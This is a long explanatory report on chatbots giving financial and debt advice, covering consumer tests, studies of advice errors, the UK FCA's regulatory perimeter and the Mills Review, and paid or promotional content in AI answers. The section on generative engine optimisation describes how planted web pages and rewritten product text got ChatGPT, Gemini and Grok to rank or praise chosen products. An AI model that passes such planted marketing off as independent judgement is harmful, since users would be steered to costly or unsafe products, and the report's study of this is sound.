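Chatbots have done better in American tests. In June 2025 Money put 25 questions to ChatGPT's o3 model and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 250 grades averaged a B, and none was lower than a C. The graders found numerous errors but no reckless advice. Kiplinger's *We Gave AI Chatbots 5 Financial Challenges. Here's How They Did*, published in 2026, compared chatbots with human financial planners on five invented cases. The journalists judged the chatbots' advice mostly sound, although ChatGPT wrongly said that a high tax exemption for inheritances would soon shrink. American users do not have the problem of getting another country's rules, which may partly explain the difference from Which?'s results. The grading also differed, since an answer with minimal issues could still get a B from Money.

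Kiplinger's main complaint was that the chatbots rarely asked follow-up questions. When Which? asked how much it could borrow for a mortgage, however, all five tools asked for the user's salary, and three also asked about the deposit. This may be because a mortgage calculation obviously requires an income, while a chatbot can produce a neat investment plan without knowing whether the person would panic in a crash.

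*Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, October 2026) measured how much investment advice can change with a household's answer to one question about how much financial risk it would take. The study gave seven recent models the details of 800 real American households and asked what share of their savings should be in stocks. Each household had answered the risk question twice, two years apart, and the researchers changed only that answer between prompts. Where the two answers differed, the recommended share moved by 24 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model. For someone with $50,000, that would move roughly $12,000 to $17,500 into or out of stocks. Repeating an identical prompt moved the share by only 0.6 to 4.2 points, so randomness in the models explains little of the difference.

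Some of the households had probably changed their minds for good reasons, especially since the 2008 financial crisis fell between the two interviews. But 41% of a larger group of households gave a different answer the second time, and many people answer such questions inconsistently. In a scripted test, a single follow-up question cut the average swing from 33.5 points to 1.9 when the client corrected the answer, and the models still responded when the client confirmed a real change. Warning the models that such answers are unreliable worked less well. After the warning, they told clients unwilling to take any risk to put 22% in stocks instead of 4%.

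*One Size Fits None* (2026) also found that the models base their advice mainly on stated willingness to take risk and neglect age, income, timescale and the need for ready cash, which determine how much risk a person can afford. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) is more favourable, concluding that following the advice would move people towards standard economic guidance, with bigger savings buffers and diversified shares. When people mentioned financial hardship, the model lowered its recommended saving rate by about 10 percentage points but the proportion in stocks by only one. Both papers may be right, because a model can sensibly tell someone in difficulty to save less and still leave too much of their existing money at risk.

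Chatbots can also vary their advice based on personal details that should not affect it. Researchers at the University of Georgia gave seven chatbots cases that differed only in race and gender. According to the university's *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?*, ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek recommended larger emergency funds for women and African Americans, and Meta AI recommended fewer stocks for women. The researchers still considered the advice sound overall.

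### Why debt tips are easier than debt advice

The tools did best in the second Which? test on three questions, which asked for the value of the state pension, an explanation of equity release and tips for clearing debts. Many websites give the same tips for paying off debt, so an assistant can summarise them without knowing anything about the user. In Kiplinger's test, for example, Claude recommended paying off the debt with the highest interest rate first. That was reasonable for the person in the scenario, who earned $65,000 and owed $1,200 on a credit card.

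The same tip could lead someone else to lose their home. Suppose a tenant in Leeds owes £8,000 on credit cards at 25% interest and £1,200 in rent, and has £200 to spare this month. Ranking the debts by interest rate puts the cards first and the rent last, since rent arrears usually carry little or no interest. A debt adviser would put the rent first, because the landlord can seek to evict the tenant. British advisers call rent, council tax and energy bills priority debts for this reason. But if the card company has already started a court claim, the tenant generally has only 14 days to respond, so that debt also needs attention at once, and an assistant has to ask about court papers to rank the debts safely.

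Human designers miss such facts too. Debt Camel, a British debt blog, found that an online advice tool from the charity StepChange did not ask whether clients had received a court claim or a landlord's notice seeking possession. The tool used a fixed questionnaire, so the charity could correct this by adding two questions, but it is harder to guarantee that a chatbot will ask them every time.

Choosing between insolvency options is harder still. In England and Wales, someone who owes up to £50,000, rents their home, owns little and has no more than £75 a month to spare can often get a debt relief order, which is free to apply for and writes off most debts after a year. An individual voluntary arrangement (IVA) is a binding deal with creditors that usually lasts five or six years. Paying £70 a month for five years would cost this person £4,200, and if they fell behind, the arrangement could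 fail and leave them in debt. Money Advice Trust's *New Citizens Advice findings on IVAs "deeply troubling"* (2023) describes firms misleading people into unsuitable IVAs that left them worse off. An assistant that searches for "write off debt" may well find pages by firms that profit from IVAs. It also needs to know the user's country, home ownership, assets, income and any recent insolvency to tell which option fits.

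Social media is a particularly poor source of debt advice. *Most social media debt advice is misleading* (Glynn, 2025) reports that the debt advice firm Money Wellness and the debt collector Lowell examined 981 items from sites such as TikTok, Reddit and Facebook. They judged 64% of the advice misleading and 98% of it unreliable. Both companies have an interest in steering people away from rival advice, and a standard that 98% of items fail must be very strict. Still, Which? saw the tools citing Reddit, among other sources.

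### The few tests of debt answers

No British debt charity or public body seems to have published a test of how well general chatbots answer questions about debt. The Money and Pensions Service, which funds free debt advice in England, paid for a study of how the sector could use generative AI. Credit Connect's *Generative AI with human oversight could transform debt advice sector* (2026) describes the study's result as a framework for safe use, with no scores for chatbots' answers. Credit Connect's *MALG secures funding for debt advice research* (2026) reports that the researchers had planned to interview debt professionals. Joseph's *Harnessing AI to transform Confirmation of Advice letters* (2026) explains that the charity behind National Debtline has been trying AI for the letters that confirm advice to clients. In the DRCF's *Understanding Consumer Use of Generative AI* (2025), British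 regulators looked at how people use AI for debt advice and the harms it causes. The FCA ran a pilot that compared AI-written guidance with ordinary web pages, but it concerned cash savings, not debt (Financial Institutions News, 2025).

The most direct consumer test is Australian: for CHOICE's *Can you rely on AI for money advice?* (2024), journalists asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI four questions that a person in hardship might ask, and showed the answers to financial counsellors. ChatGPT and Meta AI referred people who could not pay their mortgage to American services, while Gemini named Australia's National Debt Helpline. When asked whether payday loans are good, ChatGPT listed advantages such as quick cash and no credit check, but the other two warned about high interest and the risk of a debt trap. One counsellor called the balanced list "fundamentally dangerous" for desperate people.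 Another said that someone who wants a payday loan to buy food may need emergency food relief instead, which a chatbot would learn only by asking what the money was for.

ChatGPT made one serious error about debt in Money's American test. It told people with federal student loans that they could still apply to Fresh Start, a scheme that helped borrowers in default return to good standing. The scheme had ended the previous autumn, and the government had resumed collecting defaulted loans in May 2025. A borrower who relied on the answer could have wasted time while their wages or tax refunds were at risk.

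In *Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences*, Hiray, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on questions drawn from real credit card agreements. The best models answered about 79% correctly when figures within 5% were accepted. The researchers also examined 50 wrong answers by one open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b. It had applied the wrong rule or formula in 35, missed a condition in 27 and made an arithmetic error in only seven.

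One agreement in the study sets the minimum payment at 2% of the balance or $15, whichever is greater, plus anything overdue. Someone who owes $600, including $40 that is overdue, must pay $55. A model that applied only the percentage would say $12, and the borrower could face a late fee. Hiray and colleagues found that errors often arose in cases like late payments and small balances, which are more likely to affect poorer borrowers. Newer models than those in the study may make fewer of these mistakes.

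Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, tested three older models on general questions about health and money, including debt management. An AI judge given no information about the user rated the answers 5 out of 7 for safety. The same answers fell to 3, or "somewhat unsafe", when the judge was given details showing that the user was highly vulnerable, for instance because of low income, large debts and illness. Adding five of these details to the question raised the score to almost 4. No human experts checked the judge's ratings, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than its size. The finding suggests how a Which? expert could rate a debt tip highly while an adviser to someone facing eviction would reject it.

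In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models on American cases that included bankruptcy and home repossession, using questions based on 65 court decisions about people who had given legal advice without a licence. By their automated count, 58.4% of the answers contained advice that courts reserve for lawyers, and popular models have become less likely to recommend seeing one. Four lawyers then reviewed ten conversations each in their own fields, which included repossession but not bankruptcy, and found that the chatbots often failed to ask for essential facts before advising. A good test of debt answers would withhold a fact, such as an unopened court claim, unless the assistant asked for it. Debt advisers could then judge the questions it asked and the option it recommended.

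## The UK financial regulator and general-purpose chatbots

If an authorised debt adviser had told the tenant in Leeds to pay the credit cards before the rent, the tenant could complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order the adviser's firm to pay compensation. The tenant could not do this if the advice came from ChatGPT, because the FCA considers general-purpose chatbots to be outside its regulatory perimeter. Whether the FCA is right depends on a test that Parliament wrote in 2000, and the answer may differ for pensions and debts.

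### The perimeter test

Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a company needs authorisation if, by way of business, it carries on a specified activity relating to a specified kind of product. The Treasury decides which activities and products count, and the FCA can only recommend changes. The test doesn't depend on technology, as Mills (2026) points out in *The Mills Review*, so a company that advises through software needs authorisation just as one with human advisers does. Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director, led this review of AI in consumer finance for the FCA's board.

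Investment advice meets the first two parts of the test when it concerns the merits of buying, selling or keeping a particular investment. "Sell your shares in this company" counts, but "shares usually beat cash over twenty years" is too general. Personal pensions are investments for this purpose. Advice on ordinary savings accounts falls outside the test, so ChatGPT's error about the Marcus account's rate would have been unregulated even if a person had made it.

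Mills describes regulated advice as a personal recommendation based on someone's circumstances. That has been the test for most authorised firms since 2018, but an older, broader test still applies to companies without authorisation. They can break the law by recommending a particular investment even if they don't consider the customer's circumstances, so a chatbot company without authorisation can't defend itself by showing that its answers were impersonal.

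Debt counselling means advising a borrower on how to pay off or otherwise deal with a debt under a credit agreement. The advice has to concern particular debts, which can include credit cards and loans but not rent or council tax. Some gaps in the regulation of debt advice are unrelated to AI. Insolvency practitioners, who set up IVAs, can sometimes give debt advice without FCA authorisation. In its March 2026 perimeter report, the FCA also describes unregulated companies that find people in debt and pass them on to IVA providers and other firms. It has raised this problem since 2020 and says its power to prevent the harm is very limited.

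The business requirement excludes people who tip shares to their friends. According to Mills, a company meets it by carrying on the activity continuously and for commercial purposes. FCA guidance also mentions the scale of the activity and its share of the company's work. The requirement is harder to meet for investment advice, because the advising must amount to a business in its own right. Debt counselling seems to need to meet only the general requirement. A service can do so without charging anyone, and the charities that give free debt advice in Britain hold FCA authorisation.

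### What authorised firms owe their customers

An authorised investment adviser must find out about a client's finances, aims and experience before recommending anything, and the recommendation must suit the client. Debt advisers must similarly assess the customer's finances properly, act in the customer's best interests and explain the costs and risks of the options. In practice, these suitability rules require advisers to ask the follow-up questions that Kiplinger found chatbots rarely asked.

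The Consumer Duty, a broader set of FCA rules, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for ordinary customers. Firms must offer products that meet customers' needs at a fair price, and communicate so that customers can make informed decisions. An adviser could therefore break the rules by giving correct advice that customers can't understand.

A customer who receives bad advice complains to the firm first and can then go to the ombudsman free of charge. The ombudsman decides what is fair and reasonable and can award more than £400,000. If the customer accepts the decision, the firm must pay. If the firm has gone out of business, the Financial Services Compensation Scheme (FSCS) can pay instead, usually up to £85,000 for bad pension or investment advice. Its cover for debt advice is narrower and mainly applies to firms that deal with debt management plans. Customers can also sue over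 breaches of the suitability rules, but not over a breach of the Consumer Duty itself.

### A pension question and a debt question

Suppose a woman of 60 has £28,000 in an old personal pension that charges 1% a year. She has seen an advertisement for a plan that charges 0.4% and asks whether to switch. Switching would save her £168 a year in charges. But her old policy guarantees her a lifetime income of 10% of her savings each year from the age of 65, and she could get only 7% on the open market. Ignoring growth, switching would cost her £840 a year for life. Many older British pensions contain guarantees like this, often in paperwork that the owner has not read for decades.

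An authorised adviser would have to look into the old policy before recommending a switch, and would probably tell her to stay. If the adviser missed the guarantee, the ombudsman could order the firm to make up the lost income. A chatbot given only the two charges might tell her the new plan was better for her. Asked again, it might explain how charges work and tell her to check for guarantees, which would be information rather than advice.

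Her pension is worth £28,000, so she can switch providers and give up its guarantee relying only on a chatbot's answer. If it had been worth more than £30,000, her old provider would have had to check first that she had taken regulated advice, and a chatbot's answer would not have counted.

The tenant in Leeds has £200 to put towards credit cards and rent arrears, and an authorised charity would normally put the rent first. A chatbot might tell the tenant to pay the card with the highest interest rate, which is advice about a particular debt under a credit agreement. Answering a question about only the rent arrears would not have required authorisation, even though those arrears could lead to eviction.

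The table assumes that the chatbot recommends the new pension and tells the tenant to pay the card.

| | Pension: authorised adviser | Pension: chatbot | Debt: authorised charity | Debt: chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specified activity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Particular product or debt | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| By way of business | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | Arguable |
| Access to the ombudsman | Yes | No | Yes | No |
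| Compensation scheme if the provider fails | Yes | No | Depends on the service | No |

### Whether chatbots already give regulated advice

The FCA first raised general-purpose chatbots as a perimeter issue in December 2025. In its March report, the FCA says that people who use them "aren't receiving regulated advice" because general tools, unlike those built to give financial advice, aren't set up to help people with financial decisions. The FCA listed these chatbots among issues outside its perimeter, and not among those where it wants the perimeter changed.

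This reasoning resembles the intended-purpose test for medical devices, but the 2000 Act contains no such test. The company's actions are what count under the Act, and the purpose of its tool matters mainly as evidence of whether the company is in the business of advising.

In *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, lawyer Gareth Fatchett disputes the FCA's conclusion. Writing in the trade publication Professional Adviser, he argues that it "deserves serious scrutiny" and tests it by asking several widely available models for specific financial advice.

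The invented pension answer shows why the objection is plausible. In it, the chatbot names a product and comments on its merits for one person. The company behind the chatbot answers such questions every day and earns money from subscriptions. The service may also hold a lot of information about the user. In Mills's survey, between a fifth and a quarter of those who used AI for their finances had uploaded personal data or documents such as bank statements.

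The company's best reply is that its investment advice is not a business in its own right, because people mostly ask about other things. This gets less convincing as use grows. If users asked for a specific investment recommendation in one of every 10,000 questions, a service that handled a billion questions a day would still give 100,000 such recommendations daily. The company could also rely on an exemption for services that provide regularly updated news or information and whose main purpose is not investment advice. The Treasury wrote that exemption with publications in mind, and whether a court would extend it to a tool that writes a separate answer for each person is hard to predict. Another exemption can protect an overseas company with no permanent place of business in the UK if the customer approached it first.

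The company would find it harder to argue that debt advice is regulated only when it is a business in its own right. The FCA's position therefore looks fairly secure for shares and pensions but weaker for credit cards. No court seems to have ruled on either, and the FCA's opinion would not bind one. Mills also treats the matter as open, since he wants legal experts to examine how the business requirement applies to general-purpose tools. Insurance Journal (2026) reports his view that continuous and adaptive recommendations may start to look like regulated advice.

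If Fatchett is right, pension providers could have to compensate customers who acted on a chatbot's advice. When a customer buys a pension from an authorised provider because of advice that another company gave illegally, the customer can generally undo the contract and recover money and compensation from the provider. In *Adams v Options UK* (2021), the Court of Appeal applied this rule in favour of a lorry driver who had moved his pension on the advice of an unauthorised introducer. The woman who lost her guarantee might therefore have a claim against her new provider, even though it did not know she had asked a chatbot. A court can let the contract stand if that would be just and equitable, and the provider's ignorance would count strongly in its favour. Providers would still have good reason to ask every new customer about their use of AI.

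### The Mills Review

The FCA launched the review in January 2026 and published it on 6 July. Mills drew on 140 written submissions, eight focus groups and the April survey of bank account holders. Debt advice organisations told him about clients who had first asked a general-purpose chatbot, received incorrect information and then needed redirecting to a safer course of action. He warns that misinformation can keep influencing people's decisions after it has been corrected. He gives no figures, so this evidence shows that debt advisers encounter the problem but not how common it is.

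Mills concluded that the framework was sound overall. His concern about the regulatory perimeter is that a chatbot can influence a decision as much as an adviser does, while its maker has none of an adviser's duties. Authorised firms complained to him that they could not offer similarly personalised help. He also expects referral fees, paid placement and subscriptions to make general tools look more like regulated businesses, possibly before the rules change to reflect this.

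Mills's first recommendation was that the FCA review the use of general-purpose models outside the perimeter. The review would study how people use them for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debts, what harm could result, and how the existing tests apply to a conversation. The FCA would then decide whether to amend its guidance, ask the government to change the perimeter or leave things as they are. The lawyers Kirk, Toms and colleagues point out in *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* that Mills did not recommend extending the perimeter now. In one passage he asks the FCA to consider conducting the review within three to six months, and in another he recommends finishing it in that time. Under the second, stricter wording, the FCA would have until 6 January 2027 to finish.

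For the longer term, Mills recommended that the FCA ask for stronger powers. Powers under the Designated Activities Regime may suit chatbots best. The regime lets the Treasury designate an activity for the FCA to regulate without requiring full authorisation, and Mills recommended giving the FCA direct powers under it. The FCA might then require chatbot companies to keep records of financial answers, or to tell users which protections they lack. OpenAI would not have to become an authorised adviser to answer a question about ISAs. However, such rules probably wouldn't give users access to the ombudsman unless the government also provided for it.

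Mills also wants the FCA to have direct powers under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act. These would presumably let it fine a company for misleading consumers without proving that the company gave regulated advice, as the Competition and Markets Authority already can. The FCA would still have to link a chatbot's wrong answer to a consumer's decision about a product. That should be easier than it was with the liver tests, because people who ask about money are often deciding what to buy.

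Mills also wants the government to extend the powers over critical third parties beyond systemic problems. Critical third parties are suppliers whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system. The current powers are useful if several banks depend on the same AI model, but they do little for one person who gets bad pension advice.

### What people believe about their protection

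The April survey asked what would happen if something went wrong after someone took advice about investment options from a general-purpose AI tool. 40% knew that there was no formal route to redress. Of the rest, some believed in a protection that does not exist, and others said they did not know. People who expect compensation have less reason to check the advice before moving a pension than people who know they are unsure.

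In July the FCA polled 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering them. Of these, 44% thought AI-generated financial information was regulated, and 32% expected compensation from the FSCS or the ombudsman if AI advice went wrong. The 44% may overstate the confusion, because respondents could have been thinking of authorised firms' AI tools, which are subject to FCA rules, or of data protection law, which applies much more widely. The 32% is more worrying because these people expected money they would not receive. With a sample of this size, that figure could be off by three or four percentage points.

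In the same poll, 73% of these investors knew that AI can give inaccurate information, and 86% understood that they should check its sources. Yet 38% thought it was fine to make an investment decision based solely on AI output. Some people evidently know they should check the sources but don't consider it essential.

Mills's survey also suggests that the people most exposed to poor AI advice are the least wary of it. Among respondents who already used AI in financial services, 57% agreed that tools such as ChatGPT provide reliable financial information or advice. Among all respondents, only 26% agreed and 36% disagreed. Good experiences may explain part of this difference, but users can't easily tell from experience whether pension advice was sound, since the result may take decades to appear.

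### The FCA's response

In July the FCA's chair, Ashley Alder, thanked Mills and praised the FCA's existing approach, which relies on the Consumer Duty and on rules that make senior managers personally accountable. The FCA also says on its website that it does not plan extra regulations for AI. The Consumer Duty and the rules for managers cover authorised firms, so they apply to a bank's use of its own chatbot but not to ChatGPT.

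Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, gave a fuller response on 19 October in a speech at Bloomberg's UK Policy Series. The FCA published the speech as *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (Rusu, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026), Rusu said the FCA was incorporating six of Mills's seven recommendations into its current work. She also asked the makers of general-purpose tools for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" on financial information and advice.

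The FCA set no deadline for these disclaimers and, on its own view of the regulatory perimeter, cannot use its rules for authorised firms to require them. OpenAI already says that ChatGPT is no substitute for a licensed adviser, but someone could read that and still expect the ombudsman to help. A disclaimer that addressed the misunderstanding in the surveys would tell users that they cannot complain to the ombudsman or claim from the FSCS, though they might ignore it.

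Professional Adviser's *FCA: Boundary between regulated and unregulated AI financial advice becoming blurred* (2026) quotes Rusu as saying that the FCA's answer was "not simply to expand our remit" but to make the existing boundary clear. The survey behind the 40% figure asked account holders in general, so it does not show how many people who use AI for advice know that they are unprotected. The article wrongly gives the figure as a share of those users.

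Three days after the speech, Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, said the regulator would not advocate legislative change on AI, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with Mills's proposals, since the FCA cannot grant itself new powers. It also seems to rule out recommending a change to the perimeter, even though the review meant to consider one is still unpublished. The FCA could still change its mind if that review found serious harm.

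It is unclear whether the perimeter review has begun. By early December 2026, the FCA did not appear to have announced a start date or asked for evidence. EconoTimes did not name the recommendation missing from Rusu's six, so the review could be part of the FCA's current work or the one left out. According to minutes of a meeting on 30 April (HM Treasury, 2026), the Treasury's minister and the FCA's chief executive agreed to work together to understand AI's effect on the perimeter, but they set no timetable.

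### The advice gap

The FCA has good reason to be cautious because few people use the regulated alternative. Mills reports that only 9% of consumers receive traditional financial advice in a year and that £300 billion sits in low-interest accounts. If chatbots persuaded people to move all of it to accounts paying two percentage points more, savers would gain £6 billion a year, though largely at the banks' expense. If OpenAI and Google had to meet the suitability rules for every pension question, they might stop answering them in Britain. Some people would see an adviser, but others would guess or turn to social media.

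The 9% figure overstates the gap, because many people don't need advice in a given year. The FCA has also tried to narrow the gap by allowing authorised firms to offer targeted support since April 2026. This means suggesting a course of action to a group of customers with similar circumstances. For example, a pension provider could contact everyone who seems to be withdrawing money too fast. Unlike a chatbot, a firm offering targeted support can't tailor its suggestion to one person's details. Mills suggests that the FCA might relax this limit for authorised firms if AI becomes more reliable. People could then get personalised AI help from a firm that answers to the ombudsman.

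Leaving chatbots' debt advice unregulated is harder to defend than leaving their investment advice unregulated. Investment advice is often expensive, but charities give regulated debt advice for free, so someone who asks a chatbot instead loses the protection of regulation without saving any money. Some people will still prefer a chatbot because it answers at midnight or they are ashamed to talk to anyone. A chatbot company could serve them well, at very little cost, by directing anyone who mentions arrears or court papers to a free adviser.

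### American and European rules

American law, as written, might cover a general-purpose chatbot more easily than UK law. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 applies to anyone in the business of advising others about securities for compensation. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) have long interpreted this broadly. In their view, giving specific advice on more than rare and isolated occasions can put someone in the business, and compensation includes indirect benefits. The Act exempts genuine financial publications, and in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985) the Supreme Court applied that exemption to newsletters that did not tailor advice to individual clients. A chatbot that recommends a fund based on one user's salary and savings would fit the exemption poorly.

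The SEC does not appear to have brought such a case against the maker of a general-purpose chatbot. Such a case would also help users less than it would in Britain. The US Supreme Court has largely limited private claims under the Act to cancelling the advisory contract and recovering what the client paid, and the United States has no national ombudsman who can award compensation for bad investment advice.

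The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators in the EU, takes much the same position as the FCA. In 2025 it warned retail investors about relying on public AI tools, which no regulator has authorised to give investment advice. EU law defines investment advice as a personal recommendation about particular financial instruments, which is narrower than the British test for unauthorised companies. It also exempts people who advise in the course of another professional activity, if the client doesn't pay specifically for the advice. The exemption suits an accountant who comments on a client's shares, but a company that offers a chatbot free or as part of a general subscription could try to use it too.

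## Advertising and paid links inside AI answers

An AI answer with no false statements can still cost people money if it sends them to a firm that charges for something they could get free. When Which? asked ChatGPT and Perplexity how to check a tax code and claim a refund in its September 2025 test, both linked to the free government service, but also to companies that claim refunds for a fee. Which? calls these companies notorious for high charges and has seen reports of some submitting fraudulent claims. If one took 40% of a £300 refund, the customer would lose £120.

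In the 2026 test, Which? researchers asked Copilot for tips on selling a home quickly, and it showed them a sponsored link to a company that buys homes for cash. Such companies often pay less than sellers would get on the open market. Someone who accepted 85% of the value of a £250,000 home would give up £37,500, minus any savings on estate agent fees.

Copilot's link was a labelled advertisement. ChatGPT's links to tax-refund firms almost certainly were not, because OpenAI did not start testing advertisements until February 2026. The firms may still have spent money to appear in ChatGPT's answers, by writing pages that search engines and AI models tend to pick up. Which? does not say whether anyone paid for Perplexity's links.

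Marketing copy can also reach the reader as the assistant's own opinion. If a supplement company publishes an article ranking its own liver tablets first, an assistant that relies on the article might tell a user that these are the best tablets, and the user would probably take this for an independent judgement. Even a careful reader can struggle to tell what is paid for. Copilot's answer about selling a home also included a map marking a local estate agent, and Which? does not say how that agent came to be there.

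### Experiments with promotional pages

In early 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain published a page on his own website called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* reports that he got both ChatGPT and Gemini to describe him as talented at eating hot dogs, and that the trick takes about 20 minutes. Almost nobody searches for this subject, so his page, like the preprints about bixonimania, had no competition.

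Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, tested whether wording helps when a page has rivals. GEO stands for generative engine optimisation, which means making web content more prominent in AI answers. The researchers invented 80 brands and published six product pages for each, with identical specifications and almost identical prices. One page used plain template text, and each of the other five used text rewritten with a different optimisation method. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok then ranked the six.

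A method called CORE repeatedly revises a text according to how AI models rank it. Its versions ranked first for 76% of brands on ChatGPT, 68% on Grok and 66% on Gemini, compared with 17% expected by chance. But the researchers gave the assistants the page addresses, so the study does not show that an ordinary search would have found the pages. CORE had also been tuned on ChatGPT's rankings before the test. The products were invented, so no independent reviews existed to contradict the sales text. Claude, which received the text directly instead of visiting the pages, usually ranked CORE's version last, so the method does not work on every model.

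Some of these methods would be illegal for a real product. They rewrote customer reviews as well as product descriptions, and both the UK's 2024 Act and a Federal Trade Commission rule ban fake reviews. One method added statistics to make a page more persuasive, and an automated checker flagged all 80 of its descriptions for numbers that the specifications did not support.

In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a commercial operation in China. They ordered two promotional articles about a fictitious company, then used the accounts that published them to find others that posted in the same coordinated way. They found 3,755 accounts and analysed 1,985, which had published about 466,000 promotional articles. On Bilibili, a video platform that also hosts articles, the median account had nine followers, so the operation evidently relied on search engines and assistants to find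 its articles.

Most of the articles about smaller brands promoted ordinary goods, but 17% promoted health products and 14% financial services. One page that assistants cited praised a brand of quercetin, a plant compound sold as a supplement, for a "lung-clearing effect 87% ahead". Another told people with fatty liver to choose a particular brand of tablets and keep taking them.

The researchers asked nine assistants to recommend products in categories that the network's clients sell. The table shows results for five of the nine. The last column comes from a separate set of 14 questions.

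| Assistant | Cited pages written by a network account | Including copies on other sites | Including any page that names the client | Answers naming the client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenxin (Baidu) | 18% | 22% | 38% | 46% |
| Gemini | 2% | 4% | 18% | 64% |
| Google AI Overviews | 2% | 3% | 13% | 59% |
| ChatGPT | 0% | 0% | 16% | 43% |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 2% | 5% | 36% |

Tang and colleagues report that every assistant cited pages attributable to the network. ChatGPT did so only under the broadest count, which includes genuine news coverage of the client, so the study does not establish that ChatGPT cited the network. The evidence is much stronger for Baidu's Wenxin, which drew heavily on a publishing platform that Baidu also owns.

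It is also unclear how many recommendations the articles changed. Answers named the client 59% of the time when at least one cited page named it, and 15% of the time otherwise. Popularity could explain some of the difference, because a popular brand is more likely both to be written about and to be recommended. Clients that published more articles were not named more often, which is evidence against the idea that a firm can get into answers simply by paying. Answers also included unfavourable facts about clients. Of 25 answers about a stock-tipping client, 19 mentioned that a regulator had penalised it, even though the network had published articles defending it.

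### Making advertising recognisable

In the UK, the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) enforces the CAP Code, which requires advertisements to be obviously identifiable as advertising. The 2024 Act also bans paid editorial content that promotes a product without disclosing the payment. ChatGPT shows advertisements below the answer, visually separate from it and labelled "Sponsored". *Advertising in ChatGPT*, by the lawyers Farnham, Mason and Deamer (2026), points out that this may not be enough, because official guidance on the Code warns that "Sponsored" is too ambiguous.

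Osborne Clarke's *How influencer advertising can make the 'less healthy' food and drink advertising restrictions bite* reports that, in the ASA's research on influencers, people best understood the labels "Ad", "Paid Partnership" and "Commission Paid". The ASA might still accept OpenAI's design, because a separate box is easier to recognise than a word in an influencer's caption. It does not appear to have ruled on an advertisement inside an AI answer.

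EU law requires that people can identify online advertisements and the business behind them. In the United States, the FTC's endorsement guides say that anyone who recommends a product must disclose a connection to the seller that the audience would not expect and that could affect the recommendation's credibility. The FTC told search companies in 2002 to distinguish paid results from ordinary ones, and in 2013 it said this applied whatever form search took in future. Its staff wrote in 2023 that people should know when an AI answer steers them to a product because of a commercial relationship. The FTC's guidance is not binding in itself, so the agency would still have to prove deception under section 5 of the FTC Act.

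These duties do little about a tax-refund firm that has only optimised its own website, because the assistant has received no payment to disclose. But the website can be an advertisement. RPC's *ASA clarifies its jurisdiction over cross-border online ads* (2026) says the ASA covers unpaid promotional content from UK-registered companies and on .uk sites. RPC's *ASA & CAP's focus on AI influencer ad disclosures* reports that the ASA had nearly 34,000 advertisements amended or withdrawn in one year, and that 84% were unpaid posts on brands' own websites and social media accounts.

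The ASA could therefore make the firm correct a misleading page, and an assistant that searched again would find the corrected version. But the ASA could not order OpenAI to change the answer. The ASA's *Regulating the Illusion of Intelligence in Ads* explains that the Code applies to advertisements for AI products, not to what the products do.

Paid articles that pose as independent rankings are easier to act against once somebody identifies who is behind them. China's advertising law requires them to be labelled, and so would the British ban on undisclosed paid editorial. The FTC's rule on reviews also forbids a business from presenting a review site it controls as independent. Google now counts attempts to manipulate its AI answers as spam and can act against offending sites, according to Search Engine Land's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*. But if a ranking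 article appears under dozens of names, other copies may stay online after one is removed. Tang and colleagues recommend looking for accounts that post about the same client on the same day, because the network changed its article formats after critical coverage on national television but kept publishing in the same coordinated way.

None of these measures would refund the person who paid £120 for a tax claim. In the UK, consumers can sometimes cancel a contract or get money back if the seller's own misleading statement led them into it. That right generally does not cover omissions, such as failing to mention that the government offers the same service free. The customer would also have to take action against the tax-refund firm rather than OpenAI, which sold them nothing and, as far as anyone knows, earned nothing from the link.

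### Health claims, medicines and investments

A false health claim is unlawful even in a clearly labelled advertisement. British advertisers must hold evidence for an objective claim before they publish it. The FTC also expects reliable scientific evidence, usually randomised trials for claims about treating disease. For supplements, UK and EU law permits only authorised health claims and forbids any claim to treat or cure a disease. Advertising liver tablets as a treatment for fatty liver would therefore be illegal in Britain, even in a box marked "Ad". If an assistant repeats the claim in its own words, the reader may not be able to tell that it came from the seller.

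The ban on advertising prescription medicines to the public could cover more than paid advertisements. In 2009 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a Danish journalist who had promoted a rosehip product on a website. It held that information from a third party acting independently of the maker and seller can count as medicine advertising, but only if it is designed to promote the medicine. An AI answer that compares weight-loss injections because a user asked about them is probably not designed to promote them, but that would be much harder to argue if a pharmacy paid for each customer the answer sent.

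For investments, the main question is whether an answer amounts to a financial promotion. An ordinary paid advertisement for a fund clearly does, so an authorised firm generally has to issue or approve it. Chambers' *Advertising and Marketing 2025* (2025) notes that the same regime covers most cryptoassets. An unpaid answer that names a fund is a less clear case, because the FCA looks for some element of persuasion. OpenAI could say that it has no reason to persuade anybody, but it would have one if it earned commission on each account opened.

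The distinction can decide whether a customer gets their money back. Someone who invests because of an unlawful promotion has much the same right to undo the agreement and claim compensation as someone who bought a pension on an unauthorised company's advice. This remedy is far better than anything the ASA can offer, but it would not help with the tax refund or the quick house sale, because neither involves an investment.

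### Who is the advertiser when the AI writes the words?

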